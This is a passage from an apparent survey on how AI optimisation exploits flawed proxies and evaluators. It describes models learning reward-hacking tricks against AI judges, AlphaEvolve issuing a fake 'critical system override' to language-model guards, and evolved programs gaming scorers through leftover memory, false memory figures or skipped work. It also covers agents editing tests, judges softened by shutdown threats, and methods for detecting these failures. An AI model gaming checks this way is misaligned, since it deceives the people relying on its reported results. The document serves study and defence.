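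Suppose a model uses one trick in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 responses per training step, the judge rewards the trick about 3.1 times per step. If a second trick appears in only 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. The first trick should dominate the model's responses sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

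The test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges and 14 known tricks, such as a lone brace, a false system message or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The model tried these tricks by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the team planted them in a short round of preliminary training. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares so that a trick's frequency did not depend on how often judges accepted it. They measured each trick's exposure and then ran the reinforcement learning 36 times, including three runs without planted tricks.

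At least one trick took hold in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of these runs, and the trick that the model used most often did so in only two. The judges' ordinary accuracy did not predict whether they would be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 93.3%, was exploited in one of three.

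Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten new runs before training. Six of these runs had only two planted tricks, chosen so that exposure predicted a different winner from either the use rate or the acceptance rate. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six. In four of them, the winning trick was accepted less often than its rival, but the model used it about four to five times as often. In the other two, the model used the winning trick less often, but it was accepted three times as often.

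The remaining four runs repeated earlier ones with one trick blocked by a rule. Exposure correctly predicted which trick would take hold first in three of them. When the team blocked the trick that had taken hold before, another replaced it, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300. Fixing a judge's flaws one at a time may therefore help little.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem eight times and reinforces the responses that score above their group's average. On an easy problem, most of the eight responses are correct, so a trick that fools the judge scores no better than average, whereas on a hard problem it may be the only response to earn a reward. The team calculated that an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. Developers tend to prefer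 hard problems for training because models can learn more from them, but this also makes them riskier when the judge is faulty.

Exposure describes the model at the start, so it predicts only the first trick. In several runs, a different trick later replaced it, and in each case the judge accepted the later trick more often. Once nearly every response in a group uses the first trick, using it no longer earns an above-average score, so only a more reliable trick can spread.

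The audit needs about 5% as many responses as a training run, but it covers only tricks that someone has already listed. The evidence comes from one small model with planted tricks, and the three runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Planting is not always necessary, since the model that Zhao's team trained began writing "Thought process:" without it. It is still unknown whether exposure predicts as well for larger models, which may come up with tricks that nobody has listed.

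## Programs evolved against an automatic evaluator

In a search for better programs, an evaluator can run each program and measure the result, such as the size of a geometric arrangement or the time a task takes. This avoids the errors of reward models and AI judges, but a language model that writes code has many more ways to exploit a weak check than a search that changes pixels or swaps atoms.

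### The loop in AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs, to 67 problems in mathematics. The user supplies an evaluator, a few simple starting programs and a prompt, which can include expert advice. As in the loop described earlier, a language model modifies some of the best programs so far, the evaluator runs and scores each new version within a time limit, and the high scorers become the parents of later programs.

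For most of the problems, each program searched for a mathematical object instead of building one directly. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score was the score of the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of objects. This makes AlphaEvolve efficient, but it also gives the search far more chances to exploit any flaw in the scoring code than if each program built only one object.

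Several of the experiments below use OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

### Exploits in mathematics

The first problem Georgiev's team tried was about how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which calculates an area from a function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the integration to get an impossibly high score. The team would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave much less room for such errors.

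In another case the arithmetic was correct but the score measured the wrong thing. The problem was to find the lowest possible triangle density of a very large graph for each edge density. A graph is a set of dots with lines, called edges, between some of them. Its edge density is the share of all pairs of dots that are joined by an edge, and its triangle density is the share of all groups of three dots in which every pair is joined. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, so the team used the problem as a test and did not tell AlphaEvolve what it was working on.

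AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. The area soon became smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which should be impossible for any set of graphs.

The straight lines were the mistake, because Razborov's curve is made of arcs that bulge upwards, and a straight line between two points on the same arc runs below the curve. A graph with two equal groups of dots and an edge between every two dots from different groups has an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between these two points, at an edge density of 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 1/9, or 11.1%, but by Razborov's formula every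 large graph with that edge density has a triangle density of at least 11.9%. Over the whole arc, the line cuts off almost 5% of the area under the arc. All of AlphaEvolve's graphs were possible, but it had spaced them so that the lines between them cut off as much area as they could.

The team replaced the straight lines with a conservative score. Removing edges never creates a triangle, and adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. The evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and counted the area below all of these lines. In the example, the height at 7/12 becomes 2/9, or 22.2%. This is much too high, but the new method can never give a height that is too low. Only a real graph with an edge density near 7/12 can improve the score there. With this change, AlphaEvolve's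 graphs converged to Razborov's curve.

A language model inside the evaluator adds another weak point. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve was given a logic puzzle in which it had to find which of three doors hid a $110 prize by questioning guards, some of whom lie. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee the prize in theory, but they earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood them. It then tried simpler wordings, and finally a false announcement of a "critical system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth. This earned the full $110 every time but no longer solved the puzzle.

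*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, calls such exploits a frequent pattern of failure. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant.

### Exact arithmetic and guaranteed bounds

Computers normally round numbers to about 16 digits, and a search can exploit the rounding errors. Rational arithmetic avoids these errors by storing each number as a ratio of two whole numbers. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded, which they call "leaky", with a slower, more reliable one that used rational arithmetic. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use rational arithmetic and extra digits throughout.

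Exact checking can also narrow a problem. A computer would in general need infinitely many digits to decide whether a point lies exactly on a line. For a problem about points and lines, the team therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which excludes some possible arrangements.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards, so the true value must lie between them. Georgiev and colleagues suggest using Arb, a software library for interval arithmetic, to certify some arrangements of points on a sphere. Their search had accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸, so these results are very precise candidates but not yet proofs.

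A conservative score can give a guarantee without exact arithmetic. One problem asks for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator divided space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor all the way. This showed that the best solid has a volume of at least 1.81. The team estimates its actual volume at 1.84, so the guaranteed value is less than 2% below the estimate.

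The strongest check is a formal proof. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Another Google DeepMind system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Translating the proofs for four and five dimensions was too difficult at the time, so the team checked them by hand.

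### Genuine results on the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and beat it on several. The table shows some of the improvements.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid without an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
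| Points on a 100 × 100 grid without an isosceles triangle | 160 | 164 |
| Volume of a solid that fits through the corridor | 1.77 | at least 1.81 |

These results are much safer to trust than a high score alone because each is a specific object that anyone can check with their own software. For example, a reader can check that 112 points on a grid contain no isosceles triangle without knowing how the search found them.

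Most of the gains are small, and AlphaEvolve also had clear failures. On a problem about sequences of plus and minus signs, it found one of length 380 with a hint, although sequences of length 1,160 exist. Mathematicians using more traditional methods soon beat its record on a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers.

In one case, a disappointing score led the team to discover their own mistake. They expected AlphaEvolve to confirm the boundary of a region, but it could not rule out some points beyond that boundary. The team then realised that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions and that the region was probably larger than they had thought.

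### Load balancers, caches and schedulers

Software that manages computers is harder to check than a set of points, because it has to do its job correctly and quickly. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve and two similar systems on ten such problems. One was load balancing for a "mixture of experts", a language model with many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. The load balancer copies the busiest experts and spreads them over several graphics chips (GPUs) so that none has much more work than the others. Its score combined how evenly it spread the work with how fast it ran.

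One evolved program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which left out most of the work it was supposed to spread. The team added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. The search also produced a genuine improvement, a load balancer that spread the work about as well as a leading AI lab's private version and took 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

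In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) found a subtler exploit in programs that manage a cache, a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need again. When the cache is full, the program chooses what to remove, and its score is the share of requests that the cache can answer. The programs also keep notes about each stored object, which take up space. Several evolved programs, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes per object for these notes but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure, so it let them store more objects than would fit. After the team corrected the figure, the best program still did 1.2% to 13.7% better than removing the oldest object first, about as well as several programs written by people.

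In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 evolutionary runs on five tasks. They compared the best evolved programs with the best that a language model wrote without seeing earlier attempts. The largest false gain was in scheduling database transactions, where one evolutionary method appeared to be 5.06 times as good, but its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the team counted only programs that scheduled all 300 and gave both sides the same amount of computation, the ratio fell to 1.02.

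### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs. Sakana claimed that its kernels were typically 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Outside programmers soon tested some of them and found that one kernel, which Sakana had claimed was about 150 times as fast as the standard version, took about three times as long to run.

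Some kernels seem to have passed the correctness check without doing the calculation. The evaluator had already computed the right answer with the standard version, and a kernel could read that answer from memory the evaluator had not cleared. New test inputs would not have exposed this, because the evaluator would have left the new answers in memory too. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the check. It apologised, tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper and results.

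### How one exploit takes over a population

Best-of-n uses an exploit once, at the end. An evolutionary search also uses it as a parent, so a single exploit can fill the population. Suppose there are 100 programs and one is an exploit with the highest score. Each new program's parent is the best of three programs picked at random, and every child of an exploit inherits it. The chance that a parent is an exploit is then

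1 − (1 − p)³

where p is the share of exploits in the population. If each generation replaces the last, this share grows from 1% to 3%, 9%, 24%, 56% and 91%, and after six generations it is above 99.9%.

Genuine improvements spread the same way exploits do, which is why evolution works. But an exploit often scores higher than any legitimate program can, so no legitimate program can displace it. Language models may speed up the spread, because their prompts usually include the highest-scoring programs so far as examples.

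Many systems divide the population into separate "islands" to keep it varied, but this offers limited protection against the spread of an exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) used OpenEvolve's official settings, with five islands of at most five programs each. The search drew 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score. On a full island the top fifth is a single program, so one exploit could be the parent of 70% of the new programs there. After every 50 programs, the search copied the highest-scoring ones to neighbouring islands.

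In the worst scheduling run that Oved and colleagues measured, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that this exploit produced. In three runs, all the best programs the search had kept were exploits, so the team had to exclude those runs from the comparison.

### Restricting what the search can edit

One defence is to let the language model change only part of the program. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files than when it made small edits to a marked section. In one task, a rewritten program deleted the variable that held a GPU's memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In another, a program meant to find cheap routes for sending data between cloud regions left some of the data unsent, which cut the apparent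 cost by 90%.

Markers in the code are not enough, however. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers when it applied small edits, and that its default prompt did not mention them. In one run, the model changed code it was supposed to leave alone, and the team had to discard the resulting program and go back to an earlier one. *Evo-Bench* (2026) uses a stricter barrier. The AI agent that runs the search can read test results and the expected answers, but it can write only to its own files and cannot reach the scoring code.

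To measure how much restrictions reduce performance, Dwivedula and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 different amounts of freedom to write cache programs and tested the results on ten records of real storage requests. The gains are those of the best program from each experiment over a policy that removes the oldest object first.

| What the model could write | Broken rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program, by evolution | Several programs under-reported memory | 1.2–13.7% after repair |
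| Any of the simulator's code, as a coding agent | 4 of 10 programs changed read-only counters | 0.2–23% |
| A choice among eight of the least recently used objects | None | 0.05–7.8% |
| A choice among eight of the oldest objects | None | 0.01–0.2% |

The narrowest restrictions stopped the violations but also removed most of the benefit. The standard method of always removing the least recently used object already gives a gain of 0.04% to 7.5%, so the third experiment added almost nothing to it.

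The team then built Vulcan, which is less restrictive. The model writes only the rule that ranks the objects, in a language without pointers or endless loops. Trusted code collects the statistics and tracks memory, so the code the model writes can't make the memory count wrong. In the best cases, Vulcan's cache programs halved the share of requests that the cache could not answer, compared with existing methods.

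Edit restrictions protect the scoring code and the surrounding software, but they do not fix a flawed score for permitted behaviour. They would not have stopped the load balancer from ignoring most of the experts, since it was supposed to weight the experts. Preventing that required a new rule in the evaluator, similar to the rule against floating solar panels.

### Inspecting candidates during the search

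*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an AI critic that checks the planned experiment, before the search starts, for loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team has already seen. The critic was good at catching known loopholes, but other exploits still often appeared during the runs.

Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, checks for exploits during the search. A coding agent writes each program, and a second agent reads every program that passes the evaluator. If the second agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator, that program cannot become a parent. The test task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's result was a sum of about 2.636.

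Without inspection, the stronger of the two models tested reached scores above 10 billion. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The team therefore discarded every score above 3 from these runs before picking the best result. The table shows the best score from two runs in each condition. In half of the conditions, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

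| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best with inspection | Best without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

In these figures, once the false scores were removed, the runs without inspection did at least as well as those with it, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the stronger model's results. One reason may be that inspection used part of a fixed computing budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. With only two runs per condition, the small differences could also be due to chance.

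Inspection could still be useful for most engineering problems, because they lack the kind of known upper limit that exposes the worst exploits in circle packing without inspection. But the experiment doesn't show how reliable the inspector is, because the team doesn't report how many flagged programs were really exploits or how many exploits the inspector missed. The inspector was also always the weaker model, even when it was checking the stronger model's programs.

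The team concludes that more capable models produce more exploits, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two models on one task. The train puzzles in the previous section suggested the opposite, since GPT-5 gave far fewer shortcuts than its smaller versions.

A simple program may check a specific requirement better than a second agent would. Oved and colleagues checked how many transactions each schedule contained. To save time, they went through each run in order and checked a program only if its score beat the best valid one so far, which took about six checks per run instead of 200. They did this after the runs had finished, but the same check could run inside the loop to keep exploits from becoming parents.

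Rerunning a program doesn't catch everything, though. On the task of sending data between cloud regions, the simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program itself supplied. Some programs supplied false data, so their plans appeared to deliver everything at a fraction of the true price, and a second run gave the same result. The team caught them only by comparing the data with the original network.

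## Methods for checking that a proxy tracks its target

A proxy is fit for a search only if it agrees with the target among the candidates the search will produce. Agreement among ordinary candidates is much easier to measure but is weaker evidence. In the earlier worked example, two proxies had the same correlation of 0.71 with the target, yet a large search using one of them selected a candidate barely better than one picked at random. Many of the classifiers, surrogate models and AI judges described above were also accurate on ordinary inputs.

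*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) uses the term "proxy-quality gap" for the difference between a computable score and true quality. It counts the evaluator as part of an automated research system because the system's reported gains depend on the size of this gap. A claimed improvement therefore needs evidence about the evaluator as well as a high score. Psychologists and medical researchers developed standards for such evidence long before language models existed.

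### Construct validity and surrogate endpoints

In psychology, a test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. There is no perfect measure to compare such a test with, so the evidence has to come from checking many predictions about how its scores should behave.

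In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two such predictions. Scores should agree with measures of the same quality that use different methods, and they should not agree too closely with measures of different qualities. An automated essay grader might pass the first check by agreeing with human markers but fail the second by agreeing even more closely with word count.

Medical researchers use the term *surrogate endpoint* for a measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats had responded to a drug, then gave some of them that drug and the others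 a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular beats that served as the proxy. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

In 1989, the year of the trial's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for surrogate endpoints. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In symbols, the second condition is

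P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Patients with the same surrogate reading should do equally well on average, whichever treatment they received. CAST's drugs failed this condition, because they reduced irregular beats and still killed more patients.

The same condition can apply to a search if T is the target, S is the proxy score and Z is the candidate's source. Candidates from the search should then have the same average target value as ordinary candidates with the same score. The evolved images fail this test. A photograph that a classifier labels "starfish" with 99% confidence usually shows a starfish, but an evolved image labeled with the same confidence doesn't.

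Prentice's criterion is enough only if the expected target value also keeps rising with the score across the range that the search will reach. Best-of-n selects by score alone, so its winner is no worse on average than any other candidate with the same score. But if the error is heavy-tailed, the winner can still be poor because the very highest scores go with low target values.

### Measuring agreement with the target

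The most direct check is to take a sample of candidates, measure both the proxy and the target for each, and compare the results. Many searches use only the order of the scores, so a common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. How much it proves depends on how many candidates the sample contains and where they came from.

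*InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows the problem with small samples. The team evolved programs that estimate how much a treatment, such as a job training course, affects each person. Real data never contain the true effect, because each person's result is observed either with the treatment or without it. The team therefore built a proxy from observed data alone. Statistical models predict each person's result with and without the treatment, and a correction based on the person's actual result turns the difference between the predictions into a stand-in for the true effect. Programs score well mainly by matching these stand-ins.

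The team tested the proxy on benchmarks with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The table gives the correlation between the final programs' proxy scores and true scores. It also gives the error in the effects estimated by the strongest standard method and by the best evolved programs.

| Benchmark | Correlation (programs compared) | Standard method | Best evolved on true score | Best evolved on proxy |
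|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, premature infants | 0.97 (4) | 2.41 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| LaLonde, job training | 0.77 (4) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| ACIC 2016, a competition dataset | 0.50 (3) | 1.28 | 0.86 | 1.50 |

With so few programs, the correlations are very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.97 from four programs runs from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and the formula gives no interval for three programs. For a fourth benchmark, on health policy, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 over 76 checkpoints, but this covers only the part of the proxy that checks how often a program's stated range contains the answer. Checkpoints from the same run also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 76 separate programs would.

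The errors are better evidence because they measure what a search on the proxy achieved. The proxy worked well for the infants and badly for ACIC 2016, where none of the searches guided by it beat the standard method. The best results somewhat overstate how well the proxy worked, since the team could identify the best programs only by their true errors, which are unavailable with real data. For the infants, searching on the true score also gave a lower average error than searching on the proxy, 1.39 compared with 1.63.

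A larger sample can also mislead if the search is later allowed to make new kinds of changes. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval*, Nian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied search engines in which a language model finds a document by writing out its identifier, a short code. They evolved the programs that assign these identifiers. Testing one program properly meant training a billion-parameter model for five hours, so as a proxy they trained a model with about a million parameters, which took 20 minutes. The full test and the proxy both measured how often a relevant document appeared among the top 100 results.

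The proxy was checked on the starting program and 20 programs picked at random from a search, and the rank correlation was 0.90. These programs are a much better sample than a set of ordinary programs. Searches that changed only the identifiers improved the large model. But when the search could also change the training objective, the formula that a model learns to minimise, the proxy was no longer a useful guide.

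| What the search could change | Proxy score | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting system) | 52.3% | 85.8% |
| How documents get identifiers | 61.5% | 87.4% |
| Identifiers and the handling of duplicates | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| The training objective | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| The whole system | 62.9% | 76.1% |

Changing the whole system gave a higher proxy score than changing only how documents get identifiers, but the target score was 11 points lower. The team examined five programs from searches that could change the objective. All five scored higher than the starting system on the proxy and lower on the target, and the rank correlation between their proxy and target scores was −0.80. Five programs are too few to establish a negative correlation, since random rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The searches also had different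 starting points and budgets. Still, the fact that all five programs did worse on the target is good reason not to use the proxy for searches that can change the objective.

Nian and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two models share. Both have to learn the same identifiers, so a better set of identifiers tends to help both. A training objective tuned for a tiny model may not suit one that is a thousand times larger and has already learned from a lot of text. A proxy therefore needs to be checked again whenever the search can change something new. Surrogate endpoints in medicine have a similar problem, because a measurement that predicts survival for one type of drug may not do so for another.

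Some systems build the proxy to preserve the target's ranking of candidates. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that can replace a large set of test examples with a small subset. To choose the subset, the search first scores a varied group of starting candidates on every example. It then adds examples one at a time, favouring those that keep pairs of candidates in the same order as the full set and those on which candidates differ most, while avoiding duplicates of examples already chosen. On four prompt-improvement tasks, the search matched or beat a leading alternative with less than half as many evaluations.

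The method picks its examples before the search begins. Tanveer keeps poor but unusual starting candidates to widen the range of the check, but a subset that ranks these candidates correctly may not do so for the better ones that appear later. A safer procedure is to measure the target for some of the top candidates at intervals during the search, and to stop or repair the proxy when it no longer ranks them correctly. If that is impractical, control predictors like those used for molecules can give a warning with fewer resources. The Virtual Cell Challenge below includes a case of a proxy revised against a grader that could be used only a limited number of times.

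### Stress tests with controlled changes

A stress test requires fewer measurements of the target because the tester already knows how a change to an answer should affect its score. For example, rewording a correct answer should not change the score, while reversing its meaning should lower it. Any other result reveals a fault in the proxy, even if nobody knows the answer's exact quality.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used this method to test the scoring program for a benchmark of AI assistants. The assistants use a simulated smartphone for tasks such as updating contacts or ordering a cab. The scoring program, called a verifier, takes every action that changes something and compares it with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the assistant replied to, and uses an AI judge for flexible ones such as the wording of a message.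 It also checks the order of actions that depend on one another and, where it matters, their timing.

Froger and colleagues altered the reference solutions in ways known to keep them correct or break them, then checked whether the verifier gave the right verdict. These tests were quick to run, but the researchers point out that they catch only anticipated faults and that the altered solutions may not resemble what real assistants do. They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand and compared the verifier with an AI judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt.

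| Scorer | Agreement with human labels | Accepted attempts that were correct | Correct attempts that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Nearly half of the attempts that the plain judge accepted were failures. Both scorers used the same language model, so the verifier's large improvement came from dividing the work into small, specific checks. The verifier is known to reject some successful attempts because it assumes that each task has only one right set of actions. For example, it fails an assistant that sends the right message through a messaging app other than the expected one.

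Other stress tests alter the answers or the grading instructions. *RubricRobustness* takes answers that an AI judge has already scored against a list of criteria and damages them by reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts of the answer or adding irrelevant text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) changes the grading instructions instead, to check whether verdicts on the safety of AI agents stay the same when they should. It cites earlier work on evaluating language models in which formatting changes alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also proposes that benchmarks publish a "Judge Card" reporting their judge's stability alongside its accuracy.

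Information about what will happen after grading can affect an AI judge's verdict. *Context Over Content* gave three AI judges the same 1,520 responses, which ranged from clearly safe to openly harmful, and changed one sentence in the judges' instructions. The judges became more lenient when told that low scores would lead to the graded model being retrained or shut down. In the worst case, the share of unsafe content they detected fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels under one fixed set of instructions would not reveal this fault.

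A stress test can give misleading results if a change has an unintended effect on the target. Replacing a word with a rarer one may alter the meaning of the sentence, and removing a paragraph may improve a rambling essay. People therefore need to inspect a sample of the altered candidates before they attribute a changed score to a flaw in the proxy.

### Searching for exploits on purpose

An automatic search against the proxy can find faults that nobody thought to test for. The tester runs the search, inspects the highest-scoring candidates, repairs any faults and searches again. This is usually far more effective than checking random candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, a random sample of 450 has about a 4% chance of containing one. A search that tries 100,000 candidates from the same population will include about ten exploits on average, and will keep them if they have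 the highest scores.

The simplest attacks require no search, because a tester can just submit an empty answer, a constant one, a random one or a copy of the input. Nian and colleagues rejected one possible proxy with this kind of reasoning. Among their 21 programs, those that gave the same identifier to fewer documents also tended to do better on the target, with a rank correlation of −0.86 between duplicates and performance. But random identifiers would also have few duplicates, and they would contain nothing about a document's meaning for the model to learn. A search could therefore have maximised that proxy almost immediately, despite its strong correlation with performance.

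Froger and colleagues found an exploit when they used an early version of their verifier to reward an AI agent during reinforcement learning. In tasks that required only a final answer, the agent learned to send messages full of increasingly complex code. The AI judge inside the verifier accepted one message that contained only a long series of nested commands and no useful information. The team added a general check on message style, which fixed the problem and prevented further reward hacking in later experiments. The training run tested the verifier because it kept pushing the agent towards whatever the judge accepted.

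A search that finds no exploit is weaker evidence than one that finds an exploit, because a stronger or different search might still succeed. A repair can also block some exploits and miss others. One retrained image classifier, for example, resisted static but not the one-pixel search. Testers should therefore search at least as hard as the real search will, preferably with more than one method. They should also give the attacker the scoring code if the real search might obtain it.

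### Held-out tests and the shortcuts that survive them

A held-out test is useful only if it differs from the proxy in the way that matters. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) distinguishes three kinds of difference. The test can use new scenarios from the same source, such as text adventure games that the search did not use. It can also use a different dataset, or change the format, for example from plain text to an AI agent that uses tools.

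Testing on new scenarios from the same source mainly reveals overfitting. Wang and colleagues scored programs on a fifth of their simulated datasets during the search and used the rest for the final test. This prevented a program from winning by memorising one dataset, but all the datasets in a benchmark came from the same kind of simulation. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the split can't rule out that the benchmarks were in the language models' training data.

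A held-out test doesn't detect a shortcut that also works on the held-out data, as the textual cues in the chest X-ray questions did. New train puzzles checked in the old way would also have rewarded models that merely listed the trains. Renaming the trains changed the one thing those answers relied on. The designer of a held-out test therefore has to guess what a shortcut might rely on and change that.

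A held-out test also loses value each time someone uses it to make a choice. If a team tries 150 methods and picks the one with the best held-out result, that result is subject to the optimizer's curse like any other winning score. The test has become part of the search, so an unbiased estimate requires a new held-out test.

### Auditing how a score came about

An audit examines the candidate's code, the steps an agent took or its written reasoning, and can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the final score. For example, Gaia2's verifier checks each action instead of comparing only the final state of the phone, so it can distinguish an assistant that adds a wrong calendar event and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time.

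In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared ways of detecting reward hacking in programming. They gave coding agents problems in a setting where the agents could easily cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. They looked for cheating with held-out tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files, and compared the results with human reviews. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added little.

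A likely reason is that a held-out test doesn't show why a program failed. A genuine attempt with a bug fails, and so does a program that contains stored answers. A judge that reads the code can usually tell them apart. But the finding applies to clear cases, and disguised cheating would be harder to catch.

The share of attempts an audit flags is an unreliable measure of how much cheating took place. It omits any cheating the auditor missed, may include false alarms, and depends on what counts as cheating. Some auditors count only programs that exploit the scoring code, while others also count failed attempts to break the rules. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies test the same kind of AI model.

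### Several checks in one project

Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined most of these methods in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery (sycophancy) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the result, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts.

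The table lists the main checks and their part in the search.

| Check | What it measured | Part in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks | The failure, using different sources or framings | The score to maximise |
| Capability check | General knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions | Pass or fail |
| Held-out benchmark | The same failure with new scenarios, data or format | None, but it helped pick the method for later tests |
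| Petri audit | Behaviour in conversations that an AI auditor invents | None |
| Code monitors | Use of forbidden data or models, and undisclosed changes | Approval before training |

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each benchmark result is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 that training closes. For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so they couldn't win by exploiting one benchmark and ignoring the others. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

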